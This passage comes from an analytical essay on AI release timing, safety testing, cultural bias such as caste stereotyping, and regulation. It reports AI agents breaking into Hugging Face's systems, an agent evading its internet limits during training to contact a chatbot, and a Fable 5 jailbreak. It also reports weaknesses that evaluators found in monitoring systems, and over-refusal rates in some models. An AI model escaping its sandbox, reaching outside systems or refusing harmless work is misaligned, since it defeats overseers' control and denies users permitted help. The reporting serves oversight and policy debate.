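Critics thought Google was rushing to catch up with OpenAI, which had added an image generator to ChatGPT the previous autumn. Android Central's *Gemini’s fiasco proves AI is moving too fast for Google* made this argument, but it was a columnist's opinion and not based on inside information. Raghavan didn't mention the schedule. In March Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the failure was mostly due to a lack of thorough testing, which could mean too little time or too narrow a choice of tests. The design fault is documented, but nobody has publicly shown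 that the image feature went through Google's fast track for ethics reviews, so haste is only a plausible cause.

### Caste in OpenAI's models

Caste is a system of inherited social rank in South Asia. Brahmins traditionally stand at the top, and Dalits, whom higher castes once called "untouchable", still face discrimination and violence. India was already OpenAI's second-largest market when MIT Technology Review reported a test of caste bias in the company's models in October 2025.

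The magazine used 105 sentences that academics had written for an earlier study. Each had a blank that the model could fill with "Dalit" or "Brahmin", one of which matched a stereotype. GPT-5 chose the stereotype in 80 sentences (76%), compared with about half expected by chance. *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2026) gives two typical results: the sewage cleaner was often a Dalit, and the clever person was overwhelmingly a Brahmin.

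The older GPT-4o refused to complete 42% of the sentences, whereas GPT-5 almost never refused. Refusing is a crude safeguard, and OpenAI had good reasons to make its models refuse less, since people dislike a chatbot that won't answer. But with fewer refusals, users saw more of the underlying bias. Competition could have encouraged this change, though the test doesn't show that it did.

Lack of time is a poor explanation for the whole failure. The University of Washington (2024) reported in November, about nine months before OpenAI launched GPT-5, that seven of eight models produced biased text in conversations about hiring, particularly about caste. The 105 sentences the magazine used were also already public, and a developer could have run them all in an afternoon.

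The bias probably came from training data, in which upper-caste surnames appear more often beside prestigious jobs. Developers could also miss it with their usual tests. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) points out that the standard English-language bias tests cover American social categories. A model could do well on all of them without being asked about caste. The paper offers an open set of Indian tests that covers 13 categories, including caste, tribe and region.

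Later tests found the problem in other companies' models too. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) tested for bias when a person's caste was implied by characteristics instead of named. On a scale where zero means no measured bias, the open models averaged 0.60 for caste, higher than for any other kind of bias. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.23 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.15. These lower scores suggest that developers can reduce the bias considerably, but both models still leaned towards the stereotype.

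In *Sima AIunty* (2026), researchers asked models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Qwen to rate possible marriage partners. Ratings fell as the distance between two people's castes grew, and they fell most for Dalits. The models may have been partly right if the question was whether neighbours would accept a marriage, because many neighbours are prejudiced. A matchmaking service would cause harm if it used that prediction to decide whom its customers could meet.

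An audit by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate tested Grok, Gemini and Claude with everyday tasks. When asked to polish an email from "a Dalit researcher", Gemini removed the word "Dalit". Claude kept such a description in one biography and deleted it from another. Grok was more likely to keep it, but when asked to name someone doing manual scavenging, the outlawed practice of removing human waste by hand, it chose a surname linked to communities that society had forced into that work. The audit used few prompts and gives no sample sizes, so its results can't be used to rank the models. The deletions are easy to miss because the edited text would read well to anyone who didn't know why a person might choose the word "Dalit".

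These studies asked different questions from MIT Technology Review's, so they don't show whether OpenAI later fixed the fault that the magazine found.

### Sora 2 and the rules OpenAI added later

OpenAI launched Sora 2, an app for making and sharing AI videos, on September 30, 2025. People downloaded it a million times in under five days, according to UNC School of Law's *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025). Living people could decide whether others used their likeness, but users could make videos of historical figures without anyone's permission.

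Some Sora users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store or speeding away from the police, according to WBHM's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after ‘disrespectful depictions’*. His daughter Bernice King objected, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI paused all depictions of him while it strengthened its safeguards for historical figures. OpenAI announced the pause on October 16. It still saw strong free-speech reasons to allow depictions of historical figures, but it now said that families should ultimately control how others use a likeness. Other estates could also ask OpenAI to block depictions of the people they represent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*.

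King is one of the most famous people in OpenAI's own country, so the company could hardly have missed his importance through ignorance of a distant culture. It probably knew that some users would mock the dead, but it chose a permissive rule anyway. More testing might have shown how ugly the results would be, but someone would still have had to decide that a family's dignity mattered more than users' freedom.

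The dispute over Japanese characters was closer to a cultural mismatch. Sora 2 initially produced many well-known characters from anime and games unless their owners had opted out. Within days, Sam Altman promised owners more control and acknowledged how attached users were to Japanese work. A Japanese minister asked OpenAI to avoid infringing copyright. In late October, CODA, a trade body for Japanese publishers and studios, argued that Japanese law generally requires permission before a work is used and doesn't excuse a company that waits for owners to complain.

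A lawyer in Tokyo could have raised this before the launch. But American film studios objected to the same rule, so a failure to understand Japan does not fully explain OpenAI's policy. Requiring owners to object lets a company launch with more popular material and negotiate afterwards. Competition may have made that attractive, since Meta had launched Vibes, its own feed of AI videos, five days before Sora 2, but nobody has shown that OpenAI changed its copyright rule because of it.

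### How revenue decides which languages come first

A company can estimate what a test is worth to it. Suppose two million speakers of one language pay $100 each per year, while 20 million speakers of another bring in $2 each per year through advertising. Testing the product in either language costs $500,000 and prevents the loss of 1% of the annual revenue from that language. The test saves the company $2 million in the first language and $400,000 in the second, so it saves more than it costs only in the first.

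If the untested product seriously harms one user in 100,000, that would be 20 people in the first language and 200 in the second. The company has protected the smaller group because its members pay more. The product teams that ranked languages in tiers by business opportunity were doing a rougher version of this calculation.

A competitor changes the result, but it doesn't always make the test worthwhile. If it is about to take a quarter of the second market, launching first may save the company $10 million a year. The company then has a strong reason to translate the product quickly, but the test still saves only $400,000.

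Facebook's experience in Myanmar shows that expanding quickly into a new culture can go badly even without a close rival. Facebook grew to about 18 million users there, and for many of them it was practically the whole internet. Reuters reported in 2018 that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook could speak Burmese. Hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, spread on the site before and during the army's violence of 2017, which drove more than 700,000 people out of the country. In November 2018 Facebook, which by then had hired about 100 Burmese speakers, admitted that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence. Since Facebook dominated the market, a better explanation than competitive pressure is that it let its audience grow faster than its staff and had too little to lose by doing so.

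India is harder to rank by revenue because it has an enormous number of users, most of whom pay little. Its users have also found faults before anyone else, as they did when Microsoft tested its chatbot there. A company that values them mainly as future customers has an immediate reason to sign them up but a weaker reason to pay for specialist safety tests.

Governments can choose languages for other reasons. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) presents a joint test of safeguards by public bodies from countries including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. The languages tested included Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili as well as French and Mandarin Chinese.

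### When rivalry pays for local work

Without competition, many of these communities might have waited much longer for a useful product. A company with no rivals can offer Hindi speakers a mediocre chatbot and expect them to put up with it. But Google and OpenAI compete in India, and in late 2025 each offered large numbers of people there a paid plan free for a year or more. When both products are free, people may keep using the one that works better in Hindi or Tamil.

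OpenAI paid for some of this work. In November 2025, a month after the caste investigation, it published IndQA, a test of 2,278 questions on Indian culture in 12 languages. The questions came from 261 experts, including journalists, scholars and artists, who wrote in their own languages instead of translating from English. GPT-5 scored only about 35%, but OpenAI had kept questions that were difficult for its best models, so the score doesn't measure everyday performance. Even so, publishing the test and the result gave OpenAI's engineers and its rivals a score to improve on.

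Local developers add to this pressure. *All About India's Indigenous AI LLM Models* (Madgula, 2026) describes new models from Sarvam, Gnani.ai and BharatGen, which appeared around a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. AI Singapore builds SEA-LION for the languages of Southeast Asia, and the South African company Lelapa AI has released a small model for five African languages, including Swahili and Hausa. These developers can't outspend OpenAI or Google, so local knowledge is one of their few advantages. Governments support BharatGen and SEA-LION partly because they don't want to depend on foreign companies, so commercial rivalry isn't the only motive.

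The MultiJail results also support this side of the argument. The gap between languages nearly disappeared in most leading models as competition between their developers intensified. Better general language skills may be the main reason, but companies developed those skills partly to win customers. If competition always made developers neglect smaller languages, the gap should have grown.

Competition still most improves what users can notice, such as fluency. IndQA tests more than fluency, covering food, religion, law, ethics and daily life. But a model can know a lot about caste and still assume that a sewage cleaner is a Dalit. Because IndQA measures knowledge and reasoning, even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model treats people fairly or recognises a veiled threat.

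Local models are not automatically safer either. Lee and colleagues tested four models from Korean companies. Solar Open gave relatively little harmful help but refused about 19% of harmless requests, more than any other model. HyperCLOVA X, Kanana 2 and K-EXAONE rarely refused harmless requests but gave more harmful help than the typical model in the study. Their developers surely knew Korean well, so they either made different choices about safety or spent less on it.

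Local knowledge may matter more for other dangers. Lee and colleagues cite another Korean test, KSAFE-MM, which used pictures and questions about sensitive parts of Korea's history and society. In its local section, a HyperCLOVA X model was the hardest to lead into harmful answers, though it also refused most often. A developer's safety work can therefore look weak on a test about weapons and terrorism but strong on one about subjects that divide its own country.

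Customers would find such differences hard to judge even if every company published its scores. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which studied how researchers measure stereotypes across languages, warns that its results don't show that any model is fair or unfair in a given language, and advises against using its scores to choose a model.

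## What has made companies take more time?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each held back a model since 2025, although customers are unlikely to reward a company for waiting if they can't tell a carefully tested model from a rushed one. Governments have held back other models. To judge these delays, we need to know how much time each one added, which checks got the extra time, and what the company lost to its rivals by waiting.

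### OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the developer can't withdraw it later, and users can train it further to remove its safeguards. OpenAI planned to release such a model, its first since GPT-2, in mid-July 2025. On July 11, chief executive Sam Altman postponed the launch because the company needed time "to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas", according to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on August 5, about three weeks late.

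In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI researchers tested how much harm a misused copy of gpt-oss could do. They trained the model, as an attacker might, to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they used "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The trained model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had already rated below its "High" risk level in both fields.

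Three months earlier, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI ran this kind of test only on older, weaker models. The work on gpt-oss was therefore an improvement, though some of it may have started before the delay.

In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would add much to what people could already do in biology with other open models. It decided that it would not, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the maliciously trained version of gpt-oss. The comparison is reasonable, but like OpenAI's rule about rivals' safeguards, it allows one careless release to help justify the next.

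The delay probably did OpenAI little harm, since a company that can wait for a better product can usually wait a few weeks for tests as well. OpenAI had already postponed the model once, from June, for something Altman called "unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*.

There is no sign that smaller languages benefited from the extra weeks. On exam questions in 14 languages, the larger model at its highest setting scored 85.9% in Spanish and 62.4% in Yoruba. OpenAI published these scores and released the model.

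### Models that only defenders could use

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so they could secure their own software. The company said the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its advantage in finding them was less clear. The public waited about two months, until Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model.

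This delay gave other organisations time to repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. A developer can't give organisations that time by testing a model privately for longer and then releasing it to everyone at once.

Anthropic lost much of its lead by waiting. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, announced on June 26, scored 73.5% on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 74.2% for Mythos Preview. OpenAI had almost caught up on that test in less than three months.

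Google did something similar in October, but for a much shorter time. It gave Gemini 4 Carbon to a group of cyber defenders on October 28 and planned to add other trusted partners, collect feedback and refine the safeguards before releasing it more widely (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors*). Subscribers and paying developers got it on November 10 (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*), so the restricted period lasted 13 days, including nine working days.

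A company can pause before the last step of a release and still move very quickly overall. Google kept Gemini 4 Carbon from most customers for almost two weeks, even though the model led its rivals only narrowly. On October 29 it scored 59 on a widely used index of AI ability, one point above Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and two above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*. Yet Google had announced Carbon only two weeks after its previous model reached paying users. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, said Carbon showed "the pace at which we’re pushing the frontier forward".

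### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's longest interruptions affected training, which happens well before a launch. In July 2026, during a hacking test, its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. OpenAI also had early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both as reasons for slowing down.

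Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them when given only a general goal. On August 7 OpenAI stopped any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, according to the Chinese news agency Cailian Press (2026). The framework dates from 2023, so a rule that OpenAI wrote in advance seems to have helped slow the company down in this case.

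On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused one type of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. Some of that work had restarted, but its largest planned run was still on hold. Liu (2026) reports in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that OpenAI used the time to extend its monitoring, which was meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring would add about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered. OpenAI will need this extra computing for as long as the monitoring runs, even after the pause ends.

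The pause came when OpenAI had commercial reasons to avoid a delay. Liu cites reports that its revenue rose 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic said it had earned more than $11.5 billion in the same quarter. Some OpenAI investors were disappointed.

However, Altman said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. Astra came out sixteen days after the announcement. Liu quoted commenters who suspected that the pause was a publicity stunt, or a respectable excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily rule out the second possibility, because a pause for safety would look the same to them.

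OpenAI was also short of computing power. In September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because Astra was so heavily used, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). When customers are already waiting for computing power, pausing a training run costs a company less because it can use some of the same machines to serve them. There is no evidence that OpenAI paused for this reason.

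OpenAI paused again after September 20, when an AI agent got around the limits on its internet access during training and contacted a public chatbot. Beijing Business Today (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training and testing its newest models but kept ChatGPT available to customers. It also abandoned the training run involved and planned a new one with more safety training. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that the pause ended on October 1.

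On September 28, during this pause, OpenAI also delayed a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but OpenAI had to balance this against the risk that it would take unauthorised actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision by saying, "It didn't quite meet the bar," as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

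The delay came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, an obvious place to launch a model. It also came the day before AI executives met President Trump to discuss safety, when OpenAI had a reason to look careful. Both facts matter, but OpenAI gave up more by forgoing a launch at its own conference than it would have by making a statement about safety.

Anthropic also slowed some of its work after a review of its past security tests found three cases in which its models had reached outside systems. Beijing Business Today reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and paused non-essential training. Companies seldom publish figures like this. The transfer addressed the usual shortage of people as well as time.

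### Marketing, liability or alarm?

The best-documented reason for these delays is fear of what the models could do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all held models back because of fears about hacking, and OpenAI's pauses followed incidents it had described publicly. The concern with OpenAI's open-weight model was different, because the company could not undo a mistake after release.

Safety also helped sell some of the same models. Google reported that Carbon was more than twice as successful as its predecessor at writing secure code, and that in one test no attack could redirect it with instructions hidden in a document. Cyber defenders are customers as well as testers, so a restricted release can attract the people who care most about security. This suggests that companies will find it easier to delay a release when the delay impresses buyers, though their caution may still be sincere.

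Public opinion may also push companies to take more time. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported mandatory independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. But people who support such standards in a poll may still subscribe to whichever chatbot is best at the time.

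The evidence that fear of liability made companies take more time is the weakest, because none of them gave it as a reason. Their lawyers probably considered it after one company's AI broke into another's computers. But as the two-firm game showed, a firm changes its behaviour only when it expects to pay enough for a failure. Liability can also discourage companies from allowing outside evaluations, since an evaluator may find something that could later be used against them in court.

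### When a government holds a model back

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government banned everyone except US citizens from using it or its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate citizens from other users, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the government reportedly imposed the ban because Amazon had found a jailbreak that let Fable search for software flaws, which its safeguards were supposed to prevent.

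Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it gave attackers no more help than other public models did. It then worked with the government on a system to detect and block such jailbreak attempts, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. The company lost 19 days of sales of its best public model while rivals kept selling theirs. It spent those days repairing one safeguard in a model that people had already used for three days.

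The government acted earlier with OpenAI's next models. On June 26 OpenAI previewed three versions of GPT-5.6, which it had already shown to officials. At their request, it limited access to about 20 government-approved organisations. The restriction covered all three versions, although two were cheaper models that did not advance the state of the art.

Both companies cooperated but asked for a more predictable process. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of government access to become "the long-term default". The request for predictability has some merit, since a company can plan for a known testing period but not for a sudden ban.

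In the two-firm game, a firm that tested fully lost out if its rival rushed, so a rule that applies to every developer can protect testing time without making any of them fall behind. A ban on one company's product protects the public from that product, but gives the company's rivals more reason to rush while it is off the market.

An executive order of June 2026 called for a more regular process, in which companies would voluntarily give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order said this would not be a licensing system, but Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argued in October that the ban on Fable and the limits on GPT-5.6 amounted to licensing in practice.

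Thirty calendar days would be slightly longer than the EU's benchmark of 20 business days. But "up to" 30 days is a maximum, so a company could offer much less. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so the public can't check how many days the government's testers get.

### European duties and American audits

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice have to finish a risk assessment before they sell a new model in Europe. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company identifies the serious risks, tests for them, decides whether they are acceptable and reports to the EU's AI Office. It may go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

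The underlying law has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but under the timetable the European Commission could enforce it only from August 2, 2026. Its powers include demanding information or access to a model and ordering a recall. The threat of a recall can protect time for checks better than a fixed number of days, because a company that rushes may have to take its product off the market. This depends largely on whether the Commission is willing to use its powers against a popular model.

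The code requires every signatory to assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A company can include other harms it considers serious enough, but no comparable requirement makes it check the advice its AI gives in Bengali about marriage or debt.

In July 2026, the US state of Illinois passed SB 315, which requires large AI developers there to have an independent audit every year starting in 2028. They also have to publish how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. An annual audit doesn't delay any particular launch, and a company may release half a dozen models between audits. It could still help if auditors check whether the company followed its own testing schedule and report when it didn't.

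Other American measures are looser. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a California law of September 2026 lets evaluators apply for official recognition but doesn't require AI companies to hire them. A bill in Congress would make large developers undergo an assessment every six months.

The earliest deadlines come from the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work before part of what they are supposed to check has been settled.

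If the companies choose and pay those auditors, the auditors will have the same reason to be lenient as New York's exhaust inspectors. Kalkar and colleagues want to separate the people who pay for an evaluation from those who carry it out, for example by collecting fees in a common fund. A fund would remove the most obvious temptation, but someone would still have to choose the auditors and judge their work.

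### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators would work inside a company with roughly the same access as its own staff, so they could start much earlier than most outside testers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two trials. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several weaknesses the company had not known about.

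The second trial followed the Hugging Face break-in. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had behaved. They could not question the model involved or look directly at relevant data about the computer systems. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having embedded evaluators whether or not its rivals did the same. Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI. Amodei promised a continuing arrangement, which would be more useful than another short visit. If evaluators are already there while a model is being trained, they won't have to do all their work in one week to meet a launch date.

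The promises still don't give evaluators the authority to delay a release. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access for evaluators, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a way to take serious concerns to the company's board. These measures would let evaluators put pressure on executives, but executives would still decide whether to delay a release. Kalkar and colleagues report that disagreements over what evaluators may publish have already begun.

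Embedded evaluation also takes up the company's time, because its staff must answer questions and supervise the evaluators. A rival that refuses evaluators does not lose this time. However, the work can continue between launches, so it should delay each product less than one long test just before launch would.

### May rivals agree to wait?

In September 2026 Altman told OpenAI employees that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies, Siddiqui reports. A joint pause would solve the main problem in the two-firm game, but it could break competition law.

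Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to produce less, because customers then pay more for less choice. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) discusses why a pause could look like such an agreement. Companies that discussed launch dates to coordinate them might also be sharing commercial secrets. In 2024, Anthropic asked American regulators to explain which kinds of joint safety work were legal.

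Fear of a lawsuit could discourage companies from cooperating even if they would win in court. But there is no public example of AI companies dropping a planned joint delay because of it. The law also allows some cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and companies share safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

Agreed delays give good reason for suspicion. If the three leading developers stopped releasing models for six months, they could keep charging for their existing products without fear that one of them would overtake the others. They might also set safety conditions that smaller rivals could not afford. An exemption from competition law would therefore need to be narrow. For instance, it could cover a pause only when tests had found a stated danger, and let a regulator see the evidence and set an end date.

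Companies can avoid much of this trouble by pausing separately or following a government rule. Separate pauses are legal, but each company risks its rivals carrying on.

### Indonesia, Malaysia and China

Governments outside the United States and Europe have also slowed AI products, sometimes over harms that the catastrophic-risk rules barely cover. In early January 2026, X users were asking Grok to alter photographs of women, and sometimes children, to make them appear almost undressed. On January 9 the company limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, who could still make such images.

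Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, and Malaysia did so the next day. Malaysia's regulator objected that X relied mainly on users to report abuse after it happened. On January 14, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, even for subscribers. It also promised to block the creation of such images where they were illegal. Malaysia restored access on January 23 and Indonesia on February 1, after promises of further improvements.

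Indonesia and Malaysia's blocks on Grok probably helped to change the product, but British and Californian authorities were also investigating it, so it is hard to say how much the two countries achieved alone. The harm was not specific to their cultures, since women in many countries objected to it. But the two governments used their own authority to act because they decided that their citizens should not have to wait for an American company or regulator to fix the problem.

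A block of this kind comes too late to add testing time before the launch that caused it, but it may add time before the next launch if a company thinks it could lose the market again. This threat is more credible from a large country than from a small one with few paying users.

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many public AI services. Under a 2024 technical standard, they need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including threats to the state, discrimination, and violations of privacy and commercial law. In one test, the model is asked at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable.

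Under the standard, a model also cannot pass by refusing everything. It must refuse at least 95% of the questions in a test of forbidden subjects, but no more than 5% in a second test of questions it should answer. The second test covers China's political system, history, ethnic groups, culture and customs, among other subjects.

The assessment adds a lot of time. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that one company in Hangzhou failed at first without a clear explanation, and that the whole process took months. Domestic rivals face the same assessment, so going through it doesn't automatically put a company behind them.

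China's system shows that a government can make companies test a model's answers about local culture before release. But officials decide which answers are acceptable, and political control is a central purpose of the system. A chatbot could satisfy the officials by giving the approved account of Tibet and still be useless or insulting to many Tibetans.

### Which checks get the extra time?

The table compares what these measures do for severe risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and for cultural fit.

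| Measure | Extra time before release | Severe risks | Cultural fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays chosen by companies | From 13 days to about two months | Mainly hacking and biology | None reported |
| OpenAI's training pauses | Weeks, mostly earlier in development | Security, monitoring and control | None reported |
| US access before release | Up to 30 days, voluntary | Hacking and national security | None reported |
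| EU code of practice | As long as an acceptable assessment takes | Four named dangers | Only if a company counts it as a serious risk |
| Audits in Illinois | None directly | Catastrophic risks | Not required |
| Embedded evaluators | Could let testing start during training | Internal AI use and control | Not in the trials so far |
| Blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia | None, but may encourage checks next time | Not the purpose | One locally illegal harm |
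| China's assessment | Sometimes months | Some | Yes, as the government defines it |

Outside China, companies take time for culturally sensitive design mainly when they see a market in it, as Apple did when it added languages in phases. This is partly because governments can't use one test to decide whether advice to a grieving widow is suitable in both Lagos and Lima, while they can use roughly the same test everywhere to check whether a model helps people write malware.

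Kalkar and colleagues propose protecting some of this work by having independent evaluators approve a product for a particular use and group of people, rather than approve a model in general. The approval would not automatically carry over if the developer offered the product to a different population or in another country. For example, a company could not use English test results to show that its mental health chatbot was safe in Hausa.

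If every use of AI required independent checks, companies might leave out languages with few paying customers, and people such as the mothers who wrote to PROMPTS would have to wait for help. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore require these checks only where the possible harm justified them. For example, they suggest that a model used both to screen job applicants and to draft emails might need an evaluator's approval for the screening, but probably not for the emails.
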